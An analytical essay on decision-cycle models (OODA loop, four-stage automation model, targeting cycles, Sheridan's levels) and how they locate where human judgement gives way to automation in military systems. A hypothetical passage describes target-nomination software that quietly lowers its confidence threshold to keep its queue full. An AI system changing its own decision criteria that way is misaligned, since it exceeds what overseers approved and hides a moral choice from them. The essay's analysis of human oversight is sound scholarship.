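# How decision-cycle models locate the point where human judgement gives way to algorithms

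## Decision cycles and the question of where human judgement stops

A decision cycle is a model that divides deciding and acting into repeating stages. Soldiers, engineers and lawyers use such models to describe how a pilot, a headquarters or a machine gets from information to action, and increasingly to identify the stage at which a machine has taken over from a person. The best known is the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act). It comes from John Boyd (1927–1997), a US Air Force fighter pilot who later advised the Pentagon and was using the term by the mid-1970s.

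Governments now make promises in this vocabulary. When an official says that a human will stay "in the loop", anyone checking that promise has to know which decision cycle the official means, where the human sits in it, and what the human does there.

### Boyd's simple loop and his full one

In *Understanding "the Loop"* (2013), the American lawyers Marra and McNeil explain the four stages with the example of Dave, who meets a boulder while walking down a road. Dave observes the boulder, estimates its height and looks at the ground on either side. He orients himself by working out what he can do about it. The boulder is too heavy to push and too tall to climb safely, but there is open space to the left. He decides by weighing the open path against turning back or risking a climb, then acts by walking round the boulder.

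Marra and McNeil admit that the example is laboured, since a person does all this in a moment and mostly without noticing. The detail becomes useful when a machine meets the same boulder, because the machine needs sensors that register the object, some means of classifying it, and a field of view wide enough to include the land beside it. If any of these is poor, the machine may misidentify the possible paths before it chooses one.

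Textbooks usually draw the OODA loop as four boxes in a ring, each passing its result to the next. Boyd described it that way himself for years. According to Slightly East of New's *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, he was still describing a straight sequence in 1989 and had never written down what the loop was. In early 1995 he mailed a pencil draft to his associate Chet Richards and asked him to turn it into a computer graphic. Richards recalls, in Slightly East of New's *Deconstructing The Essence of Winning and Losing* (2025), that they argued mostly about which arrows inside the orientation block should be solid or dashed and which way they should point.

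Slightly East of New's *The OODA Loop and Lean* dates the finished sketch to 28 June 1995. Orientation is at the centre of the sketch, and in the version printed with Boyd's *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* it contains five linked elements: genetic heritage, cultural traditions, previous experiences, new information, and "analyses/synthesis", the work of taking ideas apart and recombining them. Boyd labelled decision a "hypothesis" and action a "test", so the results of an action feed back into what the person observes next. He also added two arrows called "implicit guidance and control", one from orientation back to observation and the other from orientation straight to action, bypassing decision.

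That second arrow is easy to overlook, but it matters. Richards (2020) explains in *Boyd's OODA Loop* that most actions in a conflict should flow directly from orientation, without explicit commands, and that a ring with a compulsory "decide" box cannot represent this. Dave acts the same way when he steps round a puddle in mid-conversation. He has walked down thousands of roads, so he does it without choosing to. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, quotes Boyd as saying that orientation "shapes the way we observe, the way we decide, the way we act".

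Critics doubt that armies work in cycles of either kind, but the difference between the two drawings affects where we look for the human part of a decision. In the ring of four boxes, a person who occupies "decide" seems to control everything that matters. In the full diagram, whoever or whatever does the orienting has already influenced what gets noticed and which options look reasonable, and some actions bypass the decision box. A machine that only interprets could therefore displace a lot of human judgement while a person keeps the formal power to choose.

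### How "the loop" became the language of automation

The phrase "human in the loop" is older than Boyd's OODA loop and originally referred to a different loop. Many people now use it to refer to Boyd's, including Marra and McNeil, who write that commentators arguing about humans in, on or out of the loop are talking about the OODA loop.

Engineers had long spoken of control loops, in which a system measures its own behaviour, compares it with a target, corrects itself and measures again, as a thermostat does. In a study for NASA, *A Review of the Field of Artificial Intelligence*, Pedelty (1965) sorted control systems into those "containing a human in the loop" and those without one. Designers left the human out only where they thoroughly understood the system and could state simple criteria for good performance. All other systems still needed a person to supply judgement, decision-making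 and adaptation.

Pedelty also described three steps that engineers repeat as machines take over from humans. They get a system working with a human in the loop, work out what the human does to control it, and design machinery that does the same. If the machinery is precise and reliable enough, they can remove the human; otherwise the human stays but has less of the tedious work to do. His example was the autopilot, which kept an aircraft stable while the pilot planned the flight, navigated, and watched for other aircraft and bad weather. He thought the second step was the hard part, because designers struggled to describe exactly what the pilot was doing. Sixty years later, anyone who asks what a human contributes to an automated system still faces this difficulty.

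Pedelty's human in the loop is a working part of the system, a pilot who flies the aircraft rather than approving the autopilot's proposals. In military use, the phrase came to mean something closer to human permission. The US Air Force's 2009 plan for unmanned aircraft, as Marra and McNeil quote it, predicted that humans would increasingly be "on the loop", monitoring the execution of certain decisions, rather than in it. The plan also gave the prospect of rapidly compressing the OODA loop as a reason to rely more on such aircraft, so it used both the engineers' phrase and Boyd's model. The Air Force replaced the plan in 2014, but "in the loop" and "on the loop" remained in use.

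The definitions that most writers now cite come from Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which the organisation produced with a clinic at Harvard Law School. They concern robotic weapons:

- With a human in the loop, the weapon can select targets and deliver force only on a human command.
- With a human on the loop, it can do both under the oversight of an operator who can override it.
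- With the human out of the loop, it can do both without any human input or interaction.

Human Rights Watch uses the term "fully autonomous weapon" for weapons with a human out of the loop, and also for those with a human nominally on the loop whose supervision is so limited that the weapon is effectively out of it. In a briefing paper on the US Defense Department's 2012 directive, Human Rights Watch (2013) pointed out that the department's term "autonomous weapon system" includes human-supervised weapons as well. The same gun, with an attentive and effective supervisor, is therefore autonomous under the directive but not fully autonomous under Human Rights Watch's definition.

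A more basic problem is that a person's position depends on which process the loop describes. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, gives the example of adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to keep its distance from the traffic ahead. A driver who steers and switches the system on is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but on the loop if the process is managing speed and distance. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, concludes that the Defense Department should stop evaluating AI in these terms. That may go too far, since the terms do distinguish a weapon that waits for a command from one that does not, but they mean little until the speaker has specified the process.

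Officials rarely say where human judgement stops. DiNapoli reports that in 2020 the general in charge of North American air defence told a Senate committee that some systems had to move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop to keep up with the speed of events. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved new targeting doctrine that describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a human initiating actions. Asked about the change, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions". The two statements may be compatible, since the doctrine concerns future systems and the official spoke of present ones, but much depends on which decisions count as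 critical.

### Prediction and judgement

Even a well-drawn loop shows only that a person is present at some stage, not whether they exercise judgement there. To tell whether they do, it helps to distinguish judgement from what machine learning does best.

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) argue in *Prediction and Judgment* that commercial machine learning has made statistical prediction cheap, which has raised the value of the good data and clear judgement it depends on. A Georgia Tech account of their article divides a decision into four parts: data about a situation, prediction (interpreting those data), judgement (choosing the best way to act given goals and values), and action. Prediction in this sense need not concern the future. For example, software that classifies a vehicle in a photograph as a rocket launcher is predicting what someone with full knowledge would call it.

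Even a good prediction does not settle what to do. Suppose software estimates a 90 per cent probability that a vehicle is a launcher. One commander considers a strike on a civilian vehicle 4 times as bad as letting a launcher escape. For her, the expected harm of striking is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 and that of holding fire is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so she strikes. Another commander considers the wrongful strike 19 times as bad. His figures are 1.9 and 0.9, so he holds fire. In general, if a wrongful strike is k times as bad as a missed launcher, striking does less expected harm only when the probability exceeds k/(k + 1), which is 80 per cent for the first commander and 95 per cent for the second. The value of k cannot be read from the photograph. Commanders seldom reason from an explicit ratio, and the law of war sets tests that no ratio can replace, but someone still has to judge, in some form, how much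 worse one error is than the other. If nobody in the room does, that judgement is probably built into the software as a threshold.

The four components closely resemble observe, orient, decide and act, but Boyd's full diagram gives reason to doubt that a machine can take over the first two stages and leave "decide" to a person without any loss. His orientation stage includes traditions and experience as well as analysis, and even a narrow prediction depends on a prior choice of categories. Somebody chose to have the software look for "launchers" and chose which examples would count as one. Johnson expects the line between machines that analyse and humans who judge to become increasingly blurred as armed forces come to depend on AI. He argues from military theory and the study of complex systems and has no measurements of people at work, so his argument is best taken as a reason to look closely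 at the handover between machine and person. Goldfarb and Lindsay conclude that reliance on AI will make the human element in war more important, but armed forces may not preserve that element even if they need it more.

### Three forms of displacement

Displacement here means the loss of human judgement at a stage of the cycle. It can happen in three ways, and two weapons that Human Rights Watch described in 2012 illustrate all three.

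Human judgement gives way most plainly when it is removed from a stage of the decision cycle, so that no person weighs anything there. South Korea's SGR-1 sentry robot could fire only on a human command, but an engineering journal reported that it also had an automatic mode. Switching to that mode would remove the soldier's judgement about whether to shoot.

Judgement can also become a formality, when a person can approve or object but has no real opportunity to weigh the case. The operator of the C-RAM, a US gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds, has half a second to override it. The defence writer Peter Singer, whom Human Rights Watch quotes, adds that few are willing to challenge what they see as the machine's better judgement.

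People can also make the judgement in advance and leave the machine to apply it. Singer locates the human share of the C-RAM's decisions mainly in its initial programming, so people did most of the deciding before the incoming round was fired.

The C-RAM appears twice because one system can displace judgement in more than one way. Displacing judgement is not always regrettable. A careful person could adopt in advance a rule to shoot down whatever is falling on the base, and Human Rights Watch accepts that stationary weapons aimed at munitions seem less dangerous to civilians, though it notes that the shrapnel can still hurt people. A rule about whom to shoot is different, because telling a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter, to take Human Rights Watch's example, means judging someone's intentions on the spot, which a programmer working years earlier cannot do.

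The loop terms are fairly good for describing the removal of a human from a decision, but poor for describing other changes in the human's role. DiNapoli objects that they set no minimum quality for the human's involvement, so a mere formality can go unnoticed, and that they leave out what people did upstream, which hides any judgement made early. An engineer who wrote a firing rule and an operator who had half a second to veto it can each be described as the human in the loop. The task for a given system is therefore to establish which judgements went into its actions, who made each one, when, and on what information.

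## Choosing a model of the decision

To establish who made which judgement, an analyst first has to divide the decision into stages, which can be done in many ways. In *Interactive OODA Processes for Operational Joint Human-Machine Intelligence*, Blaha lists nine variants and rivals of the OODA loop and observes that they have more similarities than differences. Almost all include some version of gathering information, interpreting it, choosing, and acting. They differ mainly in whether they also cover where the aim comes from, how long each step takes, what happens inside the machine, and when the cycle stops.

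It helps to try the models on a single case, such as a hypothetical nomination cell. This is a military team in which software nominates 60 targets an hour, four reviewers approve or reject each one, and a separate crew fires.

### What each model shows and leaves out

In the simple OODA loop, the cell's software observes and orients, the reviewers decide, and the crew acts. The loop is quick to draw, and almost any officer will understand it. Armed forces plan operations by different national procedures, and *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, an essay on AI and command, uses OODA because it is abstract enough to represent all of them. But the loop has only one "decide" box, which is assigned to the reviewers, so it doesn't show that the software has already chosen which 60 targets they will see.

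Engineers have a more exact alternative. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, set out to help designers decide which functions of a system to automate, and how far. Their four stages follow a simplified account of how people process information:

- Information acquisition is sensing and recording, as when a drone films a road.
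- Information analysis is drawing inferences from the data, as when software classifies a vehicle on that road.
- Decision selection is choosing among the possible actions.
- Action implementation is carrying out the choice.

A designer can automate each stage to a different degree, so a system has a level of automation for each stage rather than a single overall level. The SGR-1 sentry robot and the C-RAM gun both automate much of the sensing and analysis, but in its ordinary mode the SGR-1 leaves decision selection to a soldier, while the C-RAM automates that stage too.

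The four-stage model has no place for the aim that a decision serves, or for people who set a firing rule years earlier. Parasuraman and colleagues warn that automation changes human activity as well as replacing it, which is easy to miss if a profile is read as a simple division of labour. For example, a reviewer who used to search through imagery and now checks a label on a screen still appears under decision selection, but does different work.

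The Swedish psychologist Berndt Brehmer built his Dynamic OODA loop for headquarters. It starts from a mission, and the staff then collect information, make sense of it, form a concept of what to do, plan and issue orders. The orders lead to military activity, and sensors report its effects back. In *Agile, Antifragile, Artificial–Intelligence–Enabled Command and Control*, Simpson, El Sawah and colleagues (2021) chose Brehmer's loop over ordinary OODA as the basis for their own model of AI in command. They explain that OODA neglects command concepts, planning, delays and exit criteria, and therefore makes speed look like the whole aim.

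An exit criterion is a condition for ending the cycle, such as completion of the mission. Applying one to the nomination cell raises the question of who decides that the software should stop nominating, which a simple four-stage loop does not raise.

Delays matter because people often credit software with speeding up a whole operation when it has sped up only one part. Suppose a report takes 20 minutes to reach a headquarters, the staff need 60 minutes to understand it and plan, orders and movement take 40, and the effect takes another 30 to become visible. The cycle lasts 150 minutes. If software cuts the staff's hour to 5 minutes, the cycle still lasts 95. It is about 37 per cent shorter, but the staff have nearly 92 per cent less time to think. These figures are invented, but an analyst who draws the delays can make the same calculation for a real headquarters. The model is less useful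 for a single weapon, and it doesn't specify whether a person or a machine performs each function.

Targeting cycles are official procedures, so they include much more of the work that armed forces expect people to do. The cycle in a student guide from the US Joint Chiefs of Staff begins with the end state and the commander's objectives. Target development and prioritisation come next, then analysis of the available capabilities, then the commander's decision. US joint doctrine adds a phase for mission planning and execution and another for assessing the results. The US Air Force plans around the air tasking order, which assigns aircraft to missions, but its cycle also begins with objectives and ends with assessment.

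These cycles vary between allies as well as between services. According to the British government's summary of NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting (AJP-3.9)*, the doctrine covers the use of all military capabilities against a range of actors, not only an adversary. Yet Germany recorded a reservation in the NATO text, objecting that the current edition limits targets to entities of an adversary, and Germany keeps to the previous edition's wider reading. NATO targeting includes non-lethal measures, so the wider reading does not by itself mean that more people may be attacked. To tell which reading a force applied, an analyst needs to know which edition it was using and what reservations its government had made.

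The main weakness of a targeting cycle is that it describes what should happen, while a hurried staff may merge phases or complete the paperwork afterwards. For targets that appear at short notice, US forces also use a faster sequence (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess), which allows less deliberation than the full cycle.

### Joining a human loop to a machine loop

All the models so far treat the decision as one process whose stages are divided between human and machine. Blaha instead gives the machine its own OODA loop. In the machine's orientation stage, chip architecture replaces Boyd's genetic heritage, the operating system replaces cultural traditions, and stored knowledge and algorithms replace previous experience. The analogies are loose, but the separate loop is useful because it contains a separate decision. A machine's action may be only a change to a display. The nomination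 software therefore takes in data, interprets them, selects a target and puts it on the screen, completing a full cycle before any reviewer begins one.

Blaha describes two ways of connecting the person's loop and the machine's, a distinction that a single OODA loop does not show. In the concurrent arrangement, person and machine work in parallel and exchange messages, so the machine's output is one source of information among several. In the integrated arrangement, the output of one loop is the input of the other, and the person may see the world only through the machine. Reviewers with a live drone feed and a radio link to troops nearby are close to the concurrent arrangement. Reviewers with only the nomination screen are in the integrated one, so they share any error in the software's picture of the scene.

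Preece, Armstrong and Ashelford (2018), in *Hows and Whys of Artificial Intelligence for Public Sector Decisions*, keep a single loop but split Boyd's orientation stage between a trained model and human judgement, both of which feed into the decision. They also add the data used to train the model and the data that come back after an action, which may be used to retrain it. Readers can then ask who supplied each part. For instance, a public body might contract out the data and the model to a company but keep the decision and the action for itself.

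The split also helps describe what a person can contribute. Preece and colleagues use the term "unknown knowns" for matters that lie outside the machine's scope but within the human's knowledge. For example, a reviewer might know that a building marked as a barracks became a school last month. Their model can represent this only because it allows the person some access to the world beyond the input data. Preece and colleagues leave out Boyd's arrows of implicit guidance for simplicity, and admit that their model assumes a clearly defined human element, whereas large organisations often spread a decision among many people. Neither they nor Blaha tested whether analysts who use a joint model locate human judgement more accurately, so the case for these models rests on the distinctions they contain that other models lack.

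The table lines up the models' stages only approximately, because the models divide the work in different places. A targeting cycle, in particular, has several phases of gathering and interpreting information.

| Work | Simple OODA | Four-stage model | Dynamic OODA | US joint targeting cycle | Joint loop of Preece and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Setting the aim | No stage | No stage | Mission | End state and commander's objectives | No stage |
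| Gathering information | Observe | Information acquisition | Information collection | Part of target development | Input data |
| Interpreting it | Orient | Information analysis | Sensemaking | Target development and prioritisation; capabilities analysis | Trained model and human judgement |
| Choosing | Decide | Decision selection | Command concept, planning and orders | Commander's decision and force assignment | Decision |
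| Carrying out the choice | Act | Action implementation | Military activity | Mission planning and force execution | Action |
| Learning the result | Return to observe | Return to information acquisition | Effects, reported by sensors | Combat assessment | Feedback data |

### How the choice can change the finding

The top row of the table can matter more than the other five, as a sample target file shows in *Targeting* (2017), a set of slides from the International Society for Military Law and the Law of War (ISMLLW). The file, for an attack on a headquarters, lists the intelligence sources, the weapon (a Mk-82 bomb), an aim (to degrade the enemy's command and control) and an intent (to reduce the enemy's capacity to attack civilians in Tripoli). It gives two casualty estimates, 250 and 12, apparently for a day attack and a night attack. The file ends with the restriction "Night time attack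 only".

Suppose the nomination cell takes over this file. The software copies the location, the classification and the weapon, but not the restriction. A reviewer confirms that the building is a headquarters and approves the target, and the crew bombs it at noon.

An investigator using simple OODA would find that the software observed and oriented, a human decided, and a human acted. The investigator would naturally conclude that the reviewer exercised human judgement, but badly. An investigator using the targeting cycle would look for the commander's objectives, the casualty estimate and the conditions on the attack, and discover that somebody had already judged a daytime attack unacceptable. The software failed to pass that judgement on to the reviewer, who had no way of knowing it existed. Both investigators would agree on who pressed the button, but they would find different failures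 and recommend different repairs.

The aim can be lost in the same way. If the force had stopped attacking civilians a week earlier, the software would still be correct to classify the building as a headquarters, but the recorded reason for destroying it would no longer apply. Checking the classification would not reveal this.

Legal review is slightly harder to place. No phase of the US joint cycle has that name, and the US Air Force treats the law of war in an appendix to its doctrine. Lawyers and staff do the legal work inside the phases, for example when they validate a target during its development or estimate harm to civilians while matching weapons to targets. An analyst who uses a targeting cycle therefore also has to draw the checks inside each phase, because a diagram with only the six phase names will omit legal review almost as surely as one with four boxes.

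The targeting cycle prompts an investigator to look for a particular document or a particular lawyer. OODA can also include the commander's aims, which shape orientation, and the law, if orientation covers everything a person brings to a situation. Boyd's full diagram leaves room for that, but a category that broad doesn't show an investigator what to look for.

### The dispute over OODA

OODA is the model most officials use. Daniels (2021), in *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, argues that it makes AI look valuable mainly as a way to speed up decisions. A faster decision may be a worse one, and it can be better to wait for the moment of greatest advantage than to finish the loop early. Daniels also doubts that a model of one pilot fighting another can describe a whole campaign. In a large organisation, many people run loops at different speeds and depend on one another's results, so bad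 information can enter at more points.

Jim Storr, a former British Army officer, makes a related complaint in *The Human Face of War* (2009), arguing that armies do not in practice decide in neat repeating cycles and that air combat is a poor foundation for a general theory of war. James Hasik objects in *Beyond the Briefing* (2013) that Boyd's ideas are hard to test. Some critics would replace the model. Bryant (2003), a Canadian defence researcher, proposed a loop called CECA (critique, explore, compare, adapt), in which people compare events with how they think the operation should go. He claims that it gives critical thinking and planning a place that OODA does not.

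Frans Osinga, a Dutch air force officer who wrote a book-length study of Boyd, replies that the critics attack the four-box version of the loop. Boyd's last briefing supports Osinga. HCSS (2025), a Dutch research institute, quotes Boyd's description of the loop in that briefing as an "evolving, open-ended" process, which differs greatly from four steps performed as fast as possible. Boyd also never claimed that acting quickly on a poor orientation was the way to win.

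This answers the charge that Boyd's own model was too simple, and much of the complaint about speed. It answers the other two objections less well. Daniels acknowledges that the loop accounts for a pilot's experience, training and culture, but still doubts that it scales. The full diagram is probably harder to test than the simple one, because its arrows connect so many stages that almost any course of events would fit. Planners who promise to "accelerate the OODA loop" with AI usually have the four-box version in mind, so criticism of that version still applies to a model in use.

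An analyst can locate human judgement without settling much of this dispute, including whether faster cycles win wars. The analyst needs only a set of stages that different people can apply to the same system with similar results, and OODA could provide those even if it were useless as a theory of war. Simpson and colleagues hold nearly the reverse view, that OODA is sound as a theory of winning and losing but insufficient as a model for building a command system. Either way, the emphasis on speed remains a problem for the analyst. If the only measure of a cycle is how fast it turns, a person who stops to think shows up as a delay. Yet that person might be the only safeguard if, as Simpson and colleagues warn could happen, an over-optimised system fails to recognise an unexpected event and goes on recommending decisions rapidly.

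### Matching the model to the purpose

The four-stage model of Parasuraman and colleagues is the best starting point for comparing systems. Its terms aren't specific to any organisation, so it applies equally to a gun, a medical monitor or a benefits system, and it shows differences that a single label would hide. However, its profiles compare how tasks are allocated, and two systems with the same profile may give people very different amounts of information. If that seems likely, the comparison should also record whether the human and machine loops are concurrent or integrated.

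To reconstruct an incident, an investigator needs the procedure that the people involved were supposed to follow, in the edition they were using. Its phases correspond to documents the investigator can request: objectives, target files, casualty estimates, orders and assessments. Where software passed something to a person, a joint loop helps separate what the machine had, what it displayed and what the person knew from other sources. If the incident involved a headquarters, it is useful to add Brehmer's delays, because they show whether a correction could have arrived in time. OODA is still good for a first interview because witnesses already know it, as long as the investigator does not use its four stages as the headings of the findings.

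Someone writing a rule has a different problem, because the rule must apply to systems that nobody has built yet. Phase names from a targeting cycle suit a military order, but they are too specific for a statute and may change when the cycle is next revised. "A human must decide" is too loose, because the nomination cell would comply even if its screen omitted the night-only restriction. A safer rule would describe the work itself. It might require the person who approves a strike to see its aim, the casualty estimate and any conditions on the attack, and to have at least one source of information that the nominating software did not process.

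## Drawing the cycle and assigning each stage to a person or a machine

After choosing a model, the analyst defines the activity it describes by stating what starts the cycle, what ends it, and which people and machines it includes. People often skip this step because they assume everyone has the same cycle in mind.

### Where the cycle begins and ends

Providence's *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024) illustrates this problem with the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. A US fighter pilot finds an aircraft on radar, establishes that it is hostile and releases the missile. The missile flies to a predetermined region of sky, switches on its own radar, picks up the aircraft and calculates an intercept course. The human is out of the loop if the loop covers only the choice of that course, but in it if the loop also includes the decision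 to attack.

DiNapoli objects to loop language for four reasons: the loop is hard to delimit, and the term sets no threshold for the quality of human involvement, leaves out the work people did earlier, and misframes the relation between people and machines.

As a military parallel to the driver using cruise control, DiNapoli uses the "loyal wingman", an uncrewed aircraft that the US Air Force is developing to fly with a piloted fighter. In 2022 the Air Force Secretary, Frank Kendall, compared the pilot's role to calling plays in American football. DiNapoli doubts that we would think a coach was in a play because he called it, so the pilot may be only on the loop. But Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, considers a human who gives only the initial order to be out of the loop. The pilot's role is even harder to classify if the wingman temporarily leaves its mission to deal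 with a threat to the fighter.

The pilot chooses which aircraft to attack, and the AMRAAM missile computes its own path to the target. Stating this division explicitly removes the need to settle whether the AMRAAM is an in-the-loop weapon.

Governments can state boundaries too. According to Providence, US defence policy as of 2024 promised a human in the loop only for nuclear weapons. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised one "for all actions critical to informing and executing" the President's decisions to start or stop using them. "Critical" is again open to argument, but the promise specifies the decision and who makes it, and it also covers the information that person relies on.

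The wingman is harder, because a boundary drawn around the pilot's play leaves out anything the aircraft improvises. An analyst can draw a second cycle for the response to a threat, but only if somebody has foreseen that response. DiNapoli expects the problem to grow as AI becomes more general. He asks which system we evaluate after an accident if a car combines cruise control with automated steering and parking.

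Even an explicit boundary can favour the people who drew it. The builders of the nomination cell, with its software, four reviewers and separate firing crew, could say that the cycle starts when a nomination appears on the screen and ends when a reviewer presses a button. This description is true, and humans make every decision inside that boundary. But it leaves out nearly everything an investigator would want to know, including how the software produced the nomination and what the firing crew did after the review.

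Neither DiNapoli nor Marra and McNeil give a procedure for choosing the cycle's boundary. A workable one starts with the act that nobody can undo, here the weapon's impact, and works backwards through every step that could have changed whether the weapon struck or what it hit. For the nomination cell, the cycle then starts when sensor data reach the software and ends when someone records the result of the strike. The commander's objectives, the software's training data and any standing rules came earlier, so they go at the edge of the drawing as inputs, each labelled with the name of whoever supplied it. Analysts might still disagree about where to stop, but a reader can see what each left out.

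### What a clear boundary leaves unsolved

So an explicit boundary answers most of the complaint that loops are hard to delimit. DiNapoli's other objections need more than that.

On the quality of human involvement, he borrows a list from the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, who found nine roles that a human in the loop can play. These include correcting the system's errors, slowing the process down, taking the blame, and simply keeping a job in human hands, which they call the "warm body" role. A person in any of the nine roles counts as a human in the loop, and a boundary between human and machine doesn't distinguish one role from another. A stage-by-stage map does a little better because it records what each person is supposed to do, but whether they do it well has to be measured.

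His example of neglected earlier work is the destroyer USS *John S. McCain*, which collided with a tanker in the Singapore Strait in August 2017. Ten sailors died. In its first report, the Navy blamed the crew for complacency, over-confidence and failure to follow procedure. The US National Transportation Safety Board then found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. The ship was in a backup mode that let one station take the steering from another unilaterally. Control moved by accident from the helm to a neighbouring station, and the crew did not understand what had happened. If we draw the cycle around only the bridge on the night of the collision, we assign every mistake to a sailor. To include the designers' part, we also have to mark who chose how that mode would behave, and when.

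The misframing objection is the most philosophical of the four. DiNapoli and Providence both complain that people who use loop language start with a machine's process and then fit a person into it. Providence would define the human task first and then ask where a machine can best help. DiNapoli objects partly because he regards war as inherently human, but defining the human task first is useful even to someone who has no view on that.

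It is better to list the work before assigning any of it to a person or a machine. Before a strike, somebody must establish that the building is a military objective today, that the attack still serves the commander's aim, and that no restriction such as "night only" applies. Once we list these tasks, we may find that some are assigned to neither a person nor a machine. We could not find these gaps by starting with the nomination software, because that gives us only the software's steps, such as ingest, classify, rank and display, with a reviewer added at the end.

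DiNapoli would drop the loop and ask whether people can understand and shape what a system does. But anyone applying that test still needs to know which people and outcomes it concerns, so the map remains useful even to someone who accepts all four objections.

### One mission, many cycles

Marra and McNeil were as impatient with the phrase "in the loop" as DiNapoli is, but they wanted to refine it. They point out that a machine goes through many loops, hundreds or thousands in a single mission according to the shorter version of their article. Each loop ends in its own act, such as turning left, following a car or releasing a missile. A drone might choose its own flight path while its operator keeps absolute control over when and at whom it fires, so a single label for the drone would be wrong about either the flying or the firing.

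They measure how much the machine depends on a human at each stage of every cycle that matters. This replaces the question "Is there a human in the loop?" with narrower questions about which loop, which of its stages, and how much discretion the machine has to complete the loop alone.

To describe the dependence they use three attributes, which they illustrate with Hal, the machine that meets the same boulder as Dave.

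- **Frequency of operator interaction.** A remote-controlled Hal stops as soon as the human stops giving commands. A more independent Hal drives down the road alone but asks permission to go round an obstacle. At the far end, the operator presses "go" and does nothing more.
- **Tolerance of uncertainty.** A Hal without sensors cannot tell that there is a boulder. A better one can handle boulders of a size that its programmer never anticipated.
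- **Assertiveness.** This is Hal's freedom to change the plan in order to complete the mission. Suppose Hal normally considers only actions with a 90 per cent chance of success, and the one way past the boulder is a jump with an 80 per cent chance. An unassertive Hal stops and calls for help, while an assertive one lowers its threshold and jumps.

A system can rank high on one attribute and low on another. A Tomahawk cruise missile of the 1991 Gulf War would look highly autonomous by a count of interactions, because people had settled almost everything before the flight and it needed almost nothing from its operator after launch. But it could not switch targets in flight, and it could cross only terrain that people had already mapped and loaded into its memory. Marra and McNeil put it near the bottom of their spectrum.

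Software that only makes recommendations can be assertive, though this is easy to overlook because it seems to have no plan to change. Suppose the nomination software normally requires a 90 per cent probability that a vehicle is a launcher, but lowers the threshold to 80 per cent whenever it finds fewer than 60 candidates in an hour. The reviewers still see 60 nominations, but if the software's probabilities are accurate, a nomination at 80 per cent is twice as likely to be wrong as one at 90 per cent.

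By the two commanders' arithmetic, the change also means treating a wrongful strike as 4 times as bad as a missed launcher instead of 9 times. A line of code written to keep the queue full would have made this change, perhaps without anyone noticing that it involved a moral question. An analyst should therefore ask what the software does when it gets stuck, as well as what it does normally.

### Two scales for the degree of automation

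The best-known scale for measuring dependence comes from the engineer Thomas Sheridan, one of the creators of the four-stage model. Marra and McNeil reproduce its ten levels, which the table gives in slightly plainer words.

| Level | What the computer does |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Offers no help, so the human does everything |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of possible actions |
| 3 | Narrows the set to a few |
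| 4 | Suggests one action |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves |
| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human |
| 8 | Acts, then informs the human only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, then informs the human only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the human |

The important step is between levels 5 and 6, because level 6 is the first at which the machine can act without a person's agreement. Marra and McNeil overstate the human's control when they describe levels 6 to 9 as leaving varying degrees of approval or veto, since only level 6 contains a veto. At level 7 the human finds out after the machine has acted, and at level 9 the human may never find out.

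The US Air Force Research Laboratory made a different scale, which runs from 0, a remotely piloted vehicle, to 10, a fully autonomous one. It has a separate description for every stage of the OODA loop. Marra and McNeil give three of its rows:

| Air Force score | Observe | Orient | Decide | Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Flight sensors and an onboard camera | Data sent to a remote pilot, who sends back commands | Nothing on board | Remote pilot controls the vehicle |
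| 5 | Local sensors detect targets, combined with data from elsewhere | Diagnosis and management of resources across a group of vehicles | Plans its own route and avoids collisions | Group carries out a tactical plan that others assigned |
| 10 | Aware of everything in the battlespace | Coordinates as necessary | Capable of total independence | Needs little guidance of any sort |

A machine can score differently in each column. In Marra and McNeil's example, a machine that scores 10 at observing and 5 at deciding detects every object around it but needs human help with anything much more complex than avoiding collisions.

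The two scales are easy to confuse because both have a 5 and a 10. Sheridan's level 5 means that a human must approve the machine's action. The Air Force's level 5 describes the machine's ability, roughly that of coordinating with other vehicles in real time, and doesn't specify whether anyone must approve a shot. An official's report that a weapon operates "at level 5" is therefore ambiguous unless we know which scale is in use.

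The Air Force scale works well for uncrewed vehicles because it defines what each score means at each stage. It is a poor fit for the nomination software, which has no route to plan and no collisions to avoid. Sheridan's scale fits better because it is about who has the final say, but he designed it for decisions. Its levels refer to suggesting and carrying out actions, so an analyst who applies it to observing or orienting has to define what counts as an action in those stages.

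### Scoring the nomination cell

For the nomination cell, "acting" at the observe stage here means selecting which sensor data to keep, and at the orient stage it means settling on a classification. The cell might then score as follows.

| Stage | Level | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observe | 8 | The software selects from the sensor data by itself, and reviewers see the original footage only if they ask for it |
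| Orient | 7 | The software classifies each object by itself, then always displays the classification |
| Decide | 5 | The software proposes a target and passes it to the crew only if a reviewer approves |
| Act | 1 | The crew aims and fires without help from the software |

These scores are illustrative, and the reasons for them matter more than the numbers because the reasons can be checked. Another analyst might give the observe stage a 7 because a still image always accompanies the nomination, and the two analysts could settle the matter by looking at the screen.

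The levels only show order, so averaging them is meaningless, even though 8, 7, 5 and 1 average to 5.25. The step from 5 to 6 changes what happens when a reviewer does nothing, whereas the step from 8 to 9 changes who controls a notification, so the two steps can't be treated as equal.

Sheridan later said he was surprised by how seriously people had taken his published levels. Jamieson and Skraaning go further in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubting that such scales predict how people will perform in complex work and rejecting the belief that the scales help much in designing highly automated systems. If they are right, we can't infer from a 5 at the decide stage that the reviewers will catch errors. Their criticism applies less to the use of the scale here, which is only to record who is supposed to do what.

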